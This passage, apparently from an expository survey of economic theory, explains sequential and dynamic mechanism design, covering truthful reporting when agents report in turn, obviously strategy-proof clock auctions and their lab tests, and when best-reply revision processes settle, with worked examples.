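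The right eventually reaches zero or becomes unlimited, and from then on the designer either never supplies the unit or always does, whatever the agent reports. With the numbers above and the best initial right, the patient ends up with no further visits with probability 0.6 and with a visit in every round with probability 0.4, regardless of the discount factor. Decisions are therefore efficient at first and get worse later, whereas the revenue-maximizing seller's distortions fade. The seller distorts early decisions because the buyer's only advantage is her first type. The designer without money rewards honesty with promises about the future, which eventually have to be kept even if they no longer match the agent's needs.

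With many agents and several kinds of items, a designer can hand out virtual money. In *Dynamic assignment without money*, Combe, Nora and Tercieux (2025) model a very large population and study mechanisms that give each agent a random budget at the start and set virtual prices for the items at each date. They prove that, under a mild regularity condition, if agents report only how they rank the items, these are the only truthful mechanisms that are also efficient in terms of the rankings.

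All these substitutes for money rely on an agent's needs changing. If a patient's need is certain to alternate from one round to the next, the designer can let her choose between visits in all odd rounds and visits in all even rounds, and she will choose honestly if she values future visits enough. When needs tend to persist, promises of future visits work less well, because someone who doesn't need a visit now probably won't need one soon either. Guo and Hörner prove that more persistence lowers the designer's payoff in the limit as rounds become very short, and their simulations suggest that this holds more generally. If needs never change, a future visit is worth as much to the patient as a present one, apart from discounting, so the designer can't use it to separate patients who need visits from those who don't. The best policy is then to supply the visit always or never, depending on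 whether its average value covers its cost.

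## Asking agents for a fixed type in turn or in parts

When types never change, a designer could collect them all at once. Xiong's result implies that letting agents move in turn doesn't let the designer implement any more decision rules in dominant strategies. Designers still ask in turn or in parts because reports may arrive at different times, and a step-by-step procedure can be easier to follow or let agents reveal less. But an agent who answers later may know what others have said, so truth may no longer be dominant under a rule that makes it dominant in a single round.

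### Who can react to whom

Suppose Ann and Ben are choosing from a desk, a lamp and a chair. Ann gets the item she ranks first, and Ben gets whichever of the other two he ranks higher. If they submit their rankings at the same time, reporting truthfully is a dominant strategy for both, because Ann gets whatever she ranks first and Ben's ranking only decides which of the remaining two items he gets.

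Now suppose Ben reports first and Ann sees his ranking. Ben likes the desk best and the lamp second, and Ann's strategy is to claim whatever he ranks first. If he is honest, she takes the desk and he gets the lamp, but if he ranks the lamp first, she takes the lamp and he gets the desk. Truthful reporting is no longer a dominant strategy for Ben, although the allocation rule has not changed.

If Ann reports first, truthful reporting is still a dominant strategy for both. Ben can react to her report, but by then she already has her item, and nobody can react to Ben's report.

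Ann ignores her own preferences when she copies Ben. If Ben expects her to pursue her own interests by taking her favourite item whatever he says, he can safely tell the truth. Equilibrium concepts assume that agents pursue their own interests, so one might expect the problem to disappear in equilibrium.

### Lying in equilibrium

The problem remains in some auctions. Suppose bidders in a second-price auction announce their bids one after another. A bidder who values the object at 6 and has heard a bid of 10 can't gain by winning, so she might as well bid 0. In one equilibrium, the first bidder bids more than anyone could value the object, and all the others bid 0. The first bidder then gets the object for nothing, even if someone else values it more.

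Economists call a rule bossy if an agent can change someone else's payoff without changing her own. The second-price auction is bossy because a losing bid can set the winner's price. The rule for the desk, lamp and chair is not bossy when nobody is indifferent between items, because Ann can change what Ben gets only by changing what she gets.

Schummer and Velez (2021), in *Sequential Preference Revelation in Incomplete Information Settings*, show that an agent can strictly prefer to lie in equilibrium even under a rule that is not bossy and makes truth dominant in a single round. In one of their examples, four agents must divide all 4 units of a good, such as sacks of compost, among themselves. Each agent has an ideal amount, called a peak, and their payoff falls by 1 for every unit they get above or below it.

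Under the uniform rule, if the reported peaks add up to more than 4, everyone gets the same amount of compost, except that those who want less than this get their peak. If the peaks add up to less than 4, everyone gets the same amount, except that those who want more get their peak.

The peaks of Ann, Cy and Dee are 2, 2 and 2, or 2.5, 0 and 0, or 3, 0 and 0, with equal chances. Ben's peak is 1 or 2, also with equal chances and independently of the others. They report aloud in the order Ann, Ben, Cy, Dee. In the equilibrium, everyone is honest with two exceptions:

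- If Ann's peak is 3, she reports 2.5.
- If Ann ever reports 3, Ben reports 2 whatever his peak is.

The table shows what happens if Ann's peak is 3 and Ben's is 1, so that Cy and Dee want nothing.

| Ann reports | Ben reports | Ann gets | Ben gets | Cy and Dee each get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 2.5 | 1 | 2.5 | 1 | 0.25 |

Ann loses 1 by telling the truth and 0.5 by lying. If Ben's peak is 2, she gets 2 units whether she lies or not, so on average she strictly prefers to lie. If all four had been honest, each would have received exactly the amount they wanted.

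Ben overstates his peak if Ann reports 3 because he never expects that report and concludes from it that her peak is really 2. That would mean that Cy and Dee also want 2. Everyone would then get 1 unit whether Ben reported 1 or 2, so he thinks that exaggerating makes no difference. Ann lies because her honest report would mislead Ben about Cy and Dee in this way. Ben's conclusion is plausible, because if Ann's peak really were 2, she would get 1 unit whether she reported 2, 2.5 or 3. Schummer and Velez also check that the equilibrium passes standard tests of whether such beliefs are reasonable.

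Honest reporting by everyone is also an equilibrium here, as it is in any order of reporting when truth is dominant in a single round, but it isn't the only one. If all the agents knew one another's types, every equilibrium under a non-bossy rule would give them the same payoffs as honesty.

### Beliefs that rule out the problem

One can find when lying stops being profitable by working backwards from the last agent. Telling the truth is a best reply for her, so any other best reply gives her the same payoff. Because the rule is non-bossy, that reply also leaves everyone else's payoffs unchanged, so the others can treat her as if she were honest. With two agents, this completes the argument.

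With three or more agents, an agent who reports in the middle has to guess the types of those who report later. A lie may seem harmless to this agent only because she considers certain types impossible. In the compost example, Ben would have to be certain that Cy and Dee do not want 0. If every combination of the four agents' possible peaks had some chance of occurring, Ben's lie would risk leaving him with 2 units when he wanted 1.

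Under the condition that Schummer and Velez call Cartesian support, any type an agent could have is possible together with any types the others could have. The agents' types may still be correlated. When the order of reporting is fixed and known, this condition ensures that every sequential equilibrium gives all agents the payoffs they would get from honesty, and that none of them strictly gains by lying.

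When the order is random and agents see earlier reports without knowing who made them, the problem can arise even if types are independent. In another example by Schummer and Velez, 8 units are available. Three agents usually have a peak of 2.5 and occasionally 2.9 or 3, while the fourth usually wants nothing but occasionally wants 2 or 3. If the first report is 3, the others are certain it came from the fourth agent. Each remaining high-demand agent then expects everyone else to want a lot and sees no harm in claiming 3 as well.

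One of the three with a peak of 3 therefore reports 2.9 if she has to go first. She then almost certainly gets 2.9, whereas if she reported truthfully she would usually get 2.67, 2.75 or 3 with equal probability. To rule this out, all agents must have the same set of possible types, and an agent's payoff must not depend on which of the others made which report.

These conditions matter in practice because some authorities publish reports as they come in. In Wake County, North Carolina, parents can see summaries of the school preferences that others have submitted. Some Estonian municipalities list individual families' kindergarten preferences on a public website.

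### Which disclosures leave truth dominant

A designer who wants truth-telling to be a dominant strategy, and not just an equilibrium, has to control what agents learn before they answer. *On the Dominance of Truth-telling in Gradual Mechanisms* (Wang and Zheng, 2025) gives an exact test for when truth-telling is dominant in a gradual mechanism, where agents report their types step by step. At each step, the designer divides the types an agent has not yet ruled out into categories, and may tell her something about the others' answers. She chooses one category and can't contradict that choice later. The process ends once the answers determine the decision.

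A direct mechanism is the special case in which everyone gets a single form listing every type. Three kinds of change can turn any gradual mechanism into the direct one:

- asking an agent for more detail at the end
- merging two questions when the agent learns nothing between them
- withholding information from an agent

The first two never affect whether truthful reporting is dominant, so if it is dominant in the direct mechanism but not in the gradual one, the cause must be something the designer disclosed.

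Wang and Zheng's test is reaction-proofness. Suppose agent i has just learned whether agent j gave a true or a false answer of a particular kind. With everyone else's strategies fixed, the mechanism is reaction-proof if agent j does at least as well after the true answer as after the false one, whatever agent i then reports in each case. If truthful reporting is dominant in a single round, it is dominant in the gradual mechanism exactly when this condition holds for all such pairs of agents and answers.

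The mechanism fails this test when Ben reports his ranking first, because Ann can take the desk after his honest report and the lamp after his lie. It passes when Ann reports first, because Ben's reaction can't change what she gets.

A reaction can also affect an agent without giving her a reason to lie. One of Wang and Zheng's voting examples works like the following choice of a speed limit. Four residents, Ann, Ben, Cy and Dee, vote "high" or "low" in that order, and Cy sees Ann's vote. The limit is 60 if all vote high, and each low vote reduces it by 10. Each resident wants the limit to be either as high or as low as possible.

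Suppose Ann wants a high limit, and Ben and Dee vote high. If she votes high, the limit is at least 50 even if Cy reacts by voting low, and if she votes low, it is at most 50 even if Cy reacts by voting high. So she can't gain by lying, and the same holds for any other votes by Ben and Dee. But if Dee could also see Ann's vote, both Dee and Cy could react to it. An honest vote might then lead to a limit of 40 and a false one to 50, so honest voting would no longer be dominant.

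For an auction whose price rises in steps, Wang and Zheng use a stronger but simpler condition to show how much the auctioneer can reveal. The auctioneer can reveal all bidders' decisions at earlier prices, and can reveal decisions at the current price once two bidders have chosen to stay. From then on, anyone who leaves at that price is certain to lose, so the others' reactions can't affect her. With any further disclosure, truthful bidding would no longer be a dominant strategy.

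### Pivot payments when agents report in turn

Like the second-price auction, the pivot scheme is bossy, because an agent's report can change what others pay without changing the decision or the agent's own payment. *Sequential mechanism design* (Apt and Estévez-Fernández, 2018) shows how agents who report in turn can use this to lower one another's taxes.

In one of their examples, a public project costs 300, which three people share equally. It is worth 60 to Ann, 70 to Ben and 250 to Cy. Without Cy, the project would not go ahead, since Ann would lose 40 and Ben 30 after paying their shares. So if all three report at the same time, Cy pays a tax of 70 on top of his share.

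Now suppose Cy reports first, then Ann, then Ben. Once Cy has reported 250, Ann knows that her own 60 brings the total above 300, so the project will go ahead. She can report 300 instead without affecting the decision or her own payoff. The project is then worth building on the reported values even without Cy, so his tax falls to zero. If everyone follows this strategy, all taxes disappear in four of the six possible orders. The exceptions are the two orders in which Cy reports last, because nobody before him knows whether the project will go ahead.

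Apt and Estévez-Fernández call the strategy dominant because it is optimal against any fixed reports by the others. But if later agents use it, an earlier agent may have a reason to lie. Suppose the project is worth only 150 to Cy, so it shouldn't go ahead. If he reports first and claims 300, Ann and Ben will both conclude that the project is certain to go ahead and report 300 too. Cy then pays no tax and gains 50, while Ann loses 40 and Ben loses 30. If Ann and Ben had reported honestly, Cy would have owed a tax of 70 and lost 20 by lying.

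### Revealing types gradually with a balanced budget

In the earlier piano example, where the piano is worth 10 or 4 to Ann and 6 or 2 to Ben, AGV payments give Ann an incentive to report truthfully only if she doesn't know Ben's report.

*Sense and Suspense* (Celik 2013) shows how to adjust payments so that agents stay truthful when they reveal their types in stages. The designer starts with payments that make truth optimal on average in a single round. Each time agents reveal something, the designer adjusts the payments to make truth optimal given what everyone now knows. Each agent's expected adjustment is zero given what she knew before the revelation, so the adjustments don't give her a reason to change what she reveals. They also add up to zero across agents, so the budget stays balanced.

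If Ben reports first and Ann hears his report, Celik's formula gives the following payments from Ann to Ben.

| Ben's report | Ann's report | AGV payment | Adjusted payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10 | 5 | 6.5 |
| 6 | 4 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 10 | 7 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 5.5 |

If Ben reports 2, Ann now pays the same amount whatever she says, so she has no reason to lie. If he reports 6, the piano costs her an extra 6, which is worth paying only if her value is 10. For each of Ben's reports, the average payment over Ann's two possible values is the same as before, so his incentives don't change. Before she hears Ben's report, Ann's expected payoff is still 4 if her value is 10 and −1 if it is 4.

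The method requires independent types, private values, and types that can be ordered so that higher types consistently favour the same decisions. Under these assumptions, it works for any sequence of partial revelations if the decision rule is ex post monotone, meaning that a higher type never gets less of what higher types favour, whatever the others' types. In an auction, for example, a bidder's chance of winning must never fall as her value rises.

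Ex post monotonicity is sufficient but not necessary. Celik finds a weaker condition that is both necessary and sufficient, provided that types can also be ordered in the same way when decisions are random. At each stage, this condition requires monotonicity only on average over the types the others could still have, and only among the types the agent herself could still have.

In one of Celik's examples, two bidders each have a low, middle or high value with equal probability. A high bidder wins only against a middle bidder, and a middle bidder wins with probability ½ against a low bidder. Otherwise, nobody gets the object. The table shows bidder A's chance of winning.

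| Bidder B | A is low | A is middle | A is high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 | ½ | 0 |
| Middle | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| High | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 0 | 1/6 | 1/3 |

On average, A's chance of winning rises with A's value. But if A already knew that B's type was low, a high value would give A a smaller chance than a middle one, and no payments could make A report truthfully. So A has to send different signals for a middle value and a high one before hearing B's type. If A's value is low, A can send either signal, because the chance of winning never falls from low to middle or from low to high.

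### When asking in turn makes truth easier to see

A sequential procedure can also help agents recognise that reporting truthfully is their best strategy. Li (2017), in *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, calls a strategy obviously dominant if, wherever an agent could first depart from it, the worst possible result of following it from then on is at least as good as the best possible result of departing.

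In an ascending-clock auction, the price rises until only one bidder remains, who then buys at the current price. Suppose the object is worth $10 to Ann. While the price is below $10, she gets nothing by quitting and can't lose money by staying until $10. Once the price is above $10, she can't profit by staying. Her truthful strategy, staying until the price reaches $10 and then quitting, is therefore obviously dominant.

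Truthful bidding isn't obviously dominant in a sealed second-price auction. If Ann values the item at $10 and bids $10, she may lose and get nothing, while if she bids $11, she may win at a price of $4 and gain $6. To see that $11 is no better, she has to reason case by case that a bid of $10 would also have won at $4. Li proves that a strategy is obviously dominant exactly when an agent who can't reason in this way could still recognise it as dominant.

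The rule for the desk, lamp and chair shows the same difference. If Ann picks an item and Ben then picks from the other two, both have an obviously dominant strategy. If they submit rankings instead, Ben's best choice is less clear. Ranking the lamp first could get him the desk if Ann takes the lamp, while an honest ranking could get him only the lamp if Ann takes the desk.

Asking agents in turn can't always make truth obviously dominant. In top trading cycles, people who each own an object trade in circles, and each person gets the best object available to them. Truth is dominant, but Li shows that with three or more agents, no way of running the procedure makes it obviously dominant. For decisions about who is in and who is out, such as the sale of identical objects to buyers who each want one, Li finds that the only mechanisms that make truth obviously dominant are essentially clock auctions.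 Each agent may have a different clock, but the terms it offers can only get worse. *Online Appendix for Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (Li, 2019) later corrected a corner case in this result.

### Clock auctions in the laboratory

Li tested the theory on 144 people in 36 groups of four at Ohio State University. Half the groups played ten sealed second-price auctions, and the other half played ten ascending-clock auctions. Each participant knew how much the prize was worth to them, up to $130. The same groups then played ten rounds of an unfamiliar variant, in which the winner also had to beat a random markup of up to $3.

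If everyone plays the dominant strategy, the second-highest bid equals the second-highest value. The table shows the average gap between the two in dollars. The winner's expected profit in the standard auctions was only about $4.

| Auction | Rounds | Sealed bids | Clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1–5 | 8.04 | 3.19 |
| Standard | 6–10 | 4.99 | 1.77 |
| With markup | 1–5 | 3.99 | 1.83 |
| With markup | 6–10 | 3.69 | 1.29 |

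Participants also played a version of the picking game with four money prizes, where honest play only required preferring more money to less. When they submitted rankings, 36% of games didn't end in the outcome of honest play, compared with 7% when they picked in turn. A later one-round version with 404 participants and stakes twelve times as high gave similar rates of 40% and 8%.

Unlike sealed-bid auctions, clock auctions make truth obviously dominant, and they also let participants watch the price rise and see rivals drop out. A later experiment in Berlin repeated Li's two standard auctions, closely reproduced the results, and added formats that separate these features. In one, participants submitted sealed bids and then watched a clock that dropped them out automatically when the price reached their bid. Truth isn't obviously dominant in this format, because nobody can act once the clock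 starts. In another, participants bid live on the clock but couldn't see how many rivals remained. Truth is still obviously dominant there.

After the first three rounds, watching a clock accounted for about half of the improvement from sealed bids to the full clock auction. Seeing rivals drop out during live bidding accounted for almost 40%, although it doesn't affect whether truthful bidding is obviously dominant. Live bidding accounted for 12%, which was not statistically significant. It reduced errors in the first round, as Li's theory predicts, but not at the start of the auctions with a markup. This suggests that most of the clock's advantage comes from how it presents the auction, and only a small part from obvious dominance.

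### Between ordinary and obvious dominance

Obvious dominance assumes that an agent can't reason about anyone else's choices case by case. *Obvious Strategy-proofness with Respect to a Partition* (Arribillaga, Massó and Neme, 2024) relaxes this by dividing agents into groups. Each agent takes the strategies of the others in her group as given, and considers only the best and worst that agents outside it could do. This is ordinary dominance when everyone is in one group, and obvious dominance when every agent is alone.

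Suppose Ann, Ben and Cy choose between two restaurants by majority vote. Truth can't be obviously dominant for whoever votes first, because an honest vote could lose and a false one could win. But if Ann and Ben are a couple, they can vote at the same time and let Cy see their votes before he casts his. If Ann knows how Ben will vote, she can't gain by lying, because an honest vote makes her favourite win if Ben votes for it, and a false vote makes it lose if he votes against it. Cy has nothing to guess, because he either breaks a tie or can't change the result.

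Obvious dominance also assumes that agents can plan all their own future moves, which may be difficult in a long auction. Ferraioli and Ventre (2024), in *An Algorithmic Theory of Simplicity in Mechanism Design*, study agents who plan only their next k moves after the current one and allow for the worst they might do after that. Suppose an object is worth $4 to a bidder, and the clock price rises from $2 to $3, $4 and $5. If she plans only for $2 and $3, she has to consider that she might later stay in at $5 and lose $1. Quitting immediately would guarantee her $0, so staying is no longer obviously best.

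For decisions about who is in and who is out, Ferraioli and Ventre prove that truth can be obvious to agents who plan only k moves ahead only if the mechanism asks each of them at most k + 2 questions. The last question can leave an agent's result open for at most one of her types. A clock with many small price steps therefore asks too many questions of agents who plan only a few moves ahead. Marek Pycia and Peter Troyan's related notion is more permissive, because it assumes that agents can revise their plans at each move and doesn't require them to guard against their own later mistakes. Under that notion, agents need to plan only one move ahead in any mechanism where truth is obviously dominant.

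## When a process of revised reports stops

In the procedures of the previous section, agents cannot take back their reports. But friends choosing a date in an online poll can change their answers as often as they like, so the poll needs some way to end.

### Four ways in which a mechanism can end

The designer can fix the last round in advance, as in the two-week car share. The mechanism then ends after that round regardless of the reports, even if some agents would like to report again.

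A mechanism can also end because later reports would have no effect. A seller with one object has nothing left to decide after handing it over. In Guo and Hörner's mechanism, the patient's reports stop having an effect when her right to visits becomes unlimited or falls to zero.

Types may also stop changing. Suppose Ben learns in the second round what an object is worth to him and learns nothing after that. If he is honest, he will send the same report in every later round, so the designer can stop asking without losing information.

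Finally, reports may stop changing because nobody wants to revise them, as in the poll. As the car example shows, honest reports keep changing as long as types do, so this requires fixed types. For the rest of this section, types are therefore fixed, and agents change their reports only in response to one another.

### Best-reply revision

In best-reply revision, agents start from some list of reports and take turns revising their own. On her turn, an agent switches to a best reply to the others' current reports, which is a report that would give her the highest payoff if the process ended there. When the process stops, the designer applies the rules to the final reports. Arnosti, in the slides *Best-Response Mechanisms*, writes that a full description must include the starting reports, the order of turns and a rule for choosing between equally good replies. Each agent needs to know only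 her own type and the others' current reports. She ignores how the others will react, so giving best replies may not be her best plan for the whole process.

A resting point is a profile in which no agent would change her report if she had a turn. Every resting point is a stable profile, because no agent can gain by changing her report alone. A stable profile may not be a resting point, because an agent might switch to another report that is just as good as her current one. If indifferent agents always keep their current reports, the resting points are exactly the stable profiles.

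*Potentials and Weak Potentials in Acyclic and Weakly Acyclic Games* (2026) shows the difference using arrows between profiles. If the arrows mark every change that benefits the agent who makes it, the profiles with no outgoing arrows are exactly the stable ones. If they instead mark every move to a best reply, including moves between equally good ones, the only profiles with no outgoing arrows are those where every agent would lose by changing.

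### An auction that stops or cycles

Suppose Ann and Ben report whole-number values in a first-price auction for an object worth 10 to Ann and 8 to Ben. The higher report wins, the winner pays the value they reported, and Ann wins ties. Both reports start at 0, and Ben has the first turn.

| Turn | Who revises | Ann's report | Ben's report | Reviser's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ben | 0 | 1 | 7 |
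| 2 | Ann | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 3 | Ben | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| 4 | Ann | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| … | … | … | … | … |
| 13 | Ben | 6 | 7 | 1 |
| 14 | Ann | 7 | 7 | 3 |

Ben outbids Ann by 1 each time, and Ann matches him. Once both report 7, Ben can win only by reporting at least 8, which would leave him no profit, so any report from 0 to 8 gives him 0. If he keeps his 7, Ann has no reason to change either, because she would lose with 6 and pay more with 8. The process then stops at (7, 7), with both reports below the true values.

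Now suppose an indifferent bidder picks the lowest best reply. Ben drops from 7 to 0, Ann then drops to 0 because she still wins, and after 16 turns both are back where they started. They repeat this cycle forever, although (7, 7) is still a stable profile.

A third possibility is that an indifferent bidder reports the true value. Ben then raises his report from 7 to 8, Ann matches him, and the process stops at (8, 8). The auction has four stable profiles, with both reports at 7, 8, 9 or 10. The profiles at 9 and 10 are stable only because Ben loses and never has to pay what he reported.

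The example also shows that a resting point may not last if the types change. If Ben's value rose to 9 after the process had stopped at (7, 7), he would gain 1 by reporting 8, and the revisions would start again.

### When every revision raises a common function

A potential game has a single function of all the reports that rises whenever any agent benefits from changing its own report. Suppose Ann and Ben want to meet, and each names Saturday or Sunday. Each gets 1 if they name the same day and 0 otherwise. The function can equal this shared payoff.

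If agents revise one at a time and only when they gain, each revision raises the potential function. With finitely many agents and reports, the function takes only finitely many values, so the revisions must eventually stop. They stop at a stable profile, where no agent can gain by revising alone. *The Complexity of Equilibrium Refinements in Potential Games* (2025) uses this argument to compute equilibria that survive small mistakes, by running the revisions on a version of the game with tiny mistakes built in.

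The converse also holds. As *An Entropy Potential for Type-Composition Games* (2026) recounts, Monderer and Shapley proved that such a function exists exactly when every sequence of profitable changes ends. In the auction, the sum of the two reports serves as this function on the way from (0, 0) to (7, 7), since it rises by 1 with each revision. The argument fails for Ben's drop from 7 to 0 because he gains nothing by it.

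The argument also fails if agents revise at the same time. If Ann has named Saturday and Ben has named Sunday, and each switches to match the other, they still disagree and can keep swapping forever. *Simultaneous Best-Response Dynamics in Random Potential Games* (2025) points out that agents must coordinate on an order to revise one at a time, but not to revise all at once. A designer who wants a potential game's guarantee that revisions will stop therefore has to arrange for agents to take turns.

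### When repeated deletion leaves one profile

Another class of games needs no such organisation. A report is a never-best reply if, whatever the others report, the agent has a better report or an equally good one that her tie-breaking rule ranks higher. Suppose we delete all of one agent's never-best replies, then do the same for an agent in the smaller game that remains, and so on. If this leaves a single profile of reports, best-reply revision always reaches it.

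Nisan, Schapira, Valiant and Zohar proved this in *Best-Response Mechanisms* (2011). Agents can start from any reports and take their turns in any order, singly or together, as long as everyone keeps getting turns. The proof follows the deletions:

1. Count a round as complete once every agent has had at least one turn. After the first round, every agent's report is one that she chose as a best reply, so nobody is using a never-best reply, and nobody will use one again.
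2. From then on, agents respond only to reports that survived the first deletion. After another round, nobody is using a report that the second deletion removes.
3. Each further round makes at least one more deletion permanent, until every agent has only one report left.

The process therefore needs at most as many rounds as there are deletions in the shortest sequence. Each deletion removes at least one report, and each agent keeps one, so the number of deletions is at most the total number of possible reports minus the number of agents.

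The version of the auction in which indifferent bidders report their true values belongs to this class. Suppose reports can run from 0 to 10. Ben never chooses 0, 9 or 10, because whenever one of them is a best reply for him, so is 8, which he prefers. Once Ben's reports lie between 1 and 8, Ann matches him and never chooses 0, 9 or 10 either. Ben then never chooses 1, because he would either outbid her or report 8, and so Ann never chooses 1 either. Continuing this way leaves only (8, 8) after 16 deletions, fewer than the general bound of 22 − 2 = 20. Starting from (0, 0), the bidders reach (8, 8) in eight rounds if they take turns and Ben goes first, but they need 16 if they always revise at the same time.

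With the lowest-reply rule, the deletions stop while every report from 0 to 7 remains, because each is a best reply for both bidders to something the other might report. The cycle runs through exactly these reports.

Some matching problems also belong to the class. Suppose interns and hospitals each name one partner, and all hospitals rank the interns alike. The top-ranked intern and that intern's favorite hospital are each other's first choice, so naming anyone else is never a best reply for either. Once their other options are deleted, the same holds for the top-ranked remaining intern and that intern's favorite remaining hospital. According to Arnosti, the process needs at most as many rounds as there are participants. *Best-Response Mechanisms* also applies the theorem to models of how internet networks choose routes.

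### Several stable profiles and uncoordinated turns

Ann and Ben's choice of a day has two stable profiles, both on Saturday and both on Sunday, but they can keep choosing different days for ever. *Dynamics at the Boundary of Game Theory and Distributed Computing* (Jaggard, Lutz and colleagues, 2017) shows that in any game with two or more stable profiles and unique best replies, some starting profile and some order of turns keep the reports changing for ever. The order is fair, meaning that every agent gets infinitely many turns, but several agents may move at once.

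The theorem covers more than best replies. It applies to any fixed rules for choosing reports, provided that each agent has finitely many reports and meets two conditions:

- Her rule ignores her own current and past reports.
- It depends only on a limited number of recent reports by the others, and possibly on the date.

The proof uses the idea of a committed situation, one from which the process will end at the same resting point whatever the order of turns. If two committed starting profiles differ only in Ann's report and Ann moves first, she chooses the same report in both cases, since she ignores her own earlier one. The two processes are then identical, so both profiles must lead to the same end. Any profile can be reached from any other by changing one agent's report at a time, so if all starting profiles were committed, they would all lead to the same end. That is impossible with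 two resting points, so at least one starting profile is uncommitted. For example, if Ann has named Saturday and Ben Sunday, whoever moves first decides the day. Jaggard and colleagues then show that it is always possible to give any chosen agent another turn while keeping the outcome open.

Both conditions are necessary. An agent who always repeats her current report breaks the first condition, and she settles at once despite having several resting points. Bidders who keep their current report when indifferent also break it, so the theorem does not rule out that the auction with this tie rule always settles, even though it has four stable profiles. To see why the memory condition is needed, suppose Ben always copies Ann, and Ann names Sunday if Ben has ever switched from Saturday to Sunday, and Saturday otherwise. They always settle on one of the two days, because Ann never forgets such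 a switch.

The theorem proves that a bad order of revisions exists, not that it is likely. An earlier paper, *Distributed Computing with Adaptive Heuristics* (Jaggard, Schapira and Wright, 2011), shows that limiting waiting times can rule out such an order. Suppose each of five friends names Saturday if the other four all name Saturday, and Sunday otherwise. The group fails to settle only if a single vote for Sunday keeps passing from one friend to the next, with exactly two friends revising at each step. Each friend then has to sit out three steps in a row, so the group always settles if everyone must revise at least once in every three steps.

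But random choices do not always help. In another of their examples, with ten agents and three possible reports each, a stable profile can be reached from only 42 of the 59,049 possible starting profiles.

Delays make it harder for the process to settle. In *Best-Response Dynamics Out of Sync*, Engelberg, Fabrikant and colleagues (2013) let news of each change arrive late, so agents may respond to outdated reports. If best replies are unique, and there are either two agents or two reports per agent, the process is certain to settle exactly when the game is dominance solvable, meaning that only one profile remains after repeatedly deleting reports that are always worse than some other report. No algorithm can determine for every game whether the process is certain to settle.

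### How often revision settles in random games

*Best-Response Dynamics, Playing Sequences, and Convergence to Equilibrium in Random Games* (Heinrich, Jang and colleagues, 2022) studies how often the process settles across all games, by drawing every payoff at random and letting agents revise one at a time. In large games with more than two agents, this depends almost entirely on the order in which agents move. If they move in a fixed rotation, the share of games in which they reach a stable profile shrinks to zero as the game grows. If a random agent moves each time, the process reaches a stable profile in almost all large games that have one.

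Agents who revise their reports in a fixed order can easily get stuck in a cycle, while a random order eventually gives a turn to an agent whose best reply leads out of it. In one example with three agents and two possible reports each, the fixed order repeats the same four profiles forever, but a random order eventually reaches the stable profile.

With two agents, the order of turns does not matter, because an agent who takes two turns in a row changes nothing on the second. If each agent has a large number m of possible reports, the process settles with probability about √(π/m), or roughly 18% for m = 100.

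These figures are for games without any structure. A mechanism's designer chooses the rules and can aim for a potential game or one that the deletions solve, so the figures mainly show what to expect if the designer does neither.

### Agents who sometimes err

The theorem on deletions assumes that agents never make mistakes. In *Imperfect best-response mechanisms*, Ferraioli and Penna (2012) give each agent a small probability of failing to choose a best reply. They find that the order of turns then matters even in games that the deletions solve.

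In one example, agents stand in a line and each reports 0 or 1. An agent prefers 1 if everyone ahead of her reports 1, and otherwise prefers 0. The first agent has no one ahead of her, so she always prefers 1. Once she reports 1, the second agent prefers 1 too, and so on down the line. Without errors, all the agents eventually report 1, whatever order they revise in, as long as everyone keeps getting turns.

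Now suppose four agents revise in the order 1, 2, 1, 3, 1, 2, 1, 4, and then repeat. Between any two turns of an agent other than the last, someone further down the line has a turn. If an agent wrongly reports 0, someone behind her therefore copies the mistake before she can correct it, and the mistake is passed on in the same way until it reaches the last agent. The corresponding order for 21 agents takes more than a million turns, and a single error during them is likely to make the last agent's report wrong. Even if each agent errs less than once in 100,000 turns, the group can be at the stable profile with a probability of at most 10% at any given time.

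Ferraioli and Penna also prove that the process reaches the stable profile with high probability if errors are rare enough compared with the number of turns it needs. The permitted error rate falls as the number of deletions grows, as agents wait longer for their turns, and as more of them revise at once. In the line of 21, the problem is the long waits. If all 21 revised at every step, the stable profile would be at most 21 steps away, and errors that rare would hardly matter.

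### Stopping rules that a designer can impose

The designer can end the process once every agent has had a turn since the last change. If agents revise whenever they can gain, the final profile is stable. If the designer stops sooner, an agent may still want to revise. In the auction, for example, if Ann had the first turn, she would keep her report of 0. A designer who stopped there would give her the object for free while Ben still wanted to raise his report. Agents must also learn of changes promptly, since an agent may leave a report unchanged only because they have not yet heard of a change.

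This rule does not guarantee that the process will end. Bidders who pick the lowest best reply never have a round without a change. Errors can also end the process too soon. If Ben overlooks a profitable change one time in ten, and both bidders stand at 3, the process has a 10% chance of ending there. Requiring three rounds in a row without a change lowers that to 0.1%, if his oversights are independent. Ferraioli and Penna note that, when errors are rare enough, the process is likely to stay at the stable profile for many steps, so a rule that waits for several steps without a change can still end it.

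**A deadline.** A deadline guarantees that the process ends, but not that it ends at a stable profile. If the auction closes after five turns, Ann's report is 2 and Ben's is 3, so Ben gets the object even though Ann values it more and would be willing to report 3. If the deletions solve the game, the designer can do better by setting the deadline no earlier than the number of rounds in the theorem. For bidders who report their true values when indifferent, 16 rounds are enough from any starting profile.

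The designer can forbid agents to lower their reports, as in an open auction. If there is also a highest permitted report, the process must end. In the cycling version of the auction, Ben can no longer drop from 7 to 0, so the process stops at (7, 7). But an agent may be stuck with a report she regrets. If Ann starts at 9 and Ben at 0, she has to pay 9 for an object she could have had for nothing.

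**Smaller steps.** The designer can also allow smaller changes in each round. If the limits shrink fast enough, the reports must settle, but possibly at a profile that isn't stable. Suppose two bidders start at 0 and can change their reports by at most 2 in the first round, 1 in the second, ½ in the third and so on. Neither bidder's report can ever reach 4, but the stable profiles start at 7.

If the steps shrink more slowly, the reports can reach any value, but they may never settle. In fictitious play, each agent responds to the record of the other's past choices, so the hundredth choice changes the record by only about 1%. *On the Role of Tie-Breaking Rules in the Convergence of Fictitious Play* (Heymann, 2026) studies a continuous version of this process in a first-price auction. Two bidders each value the object at 1 with probability ⅓ and at 0 otherwise, and can bid 0, 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3.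 A coin toss decides ties.

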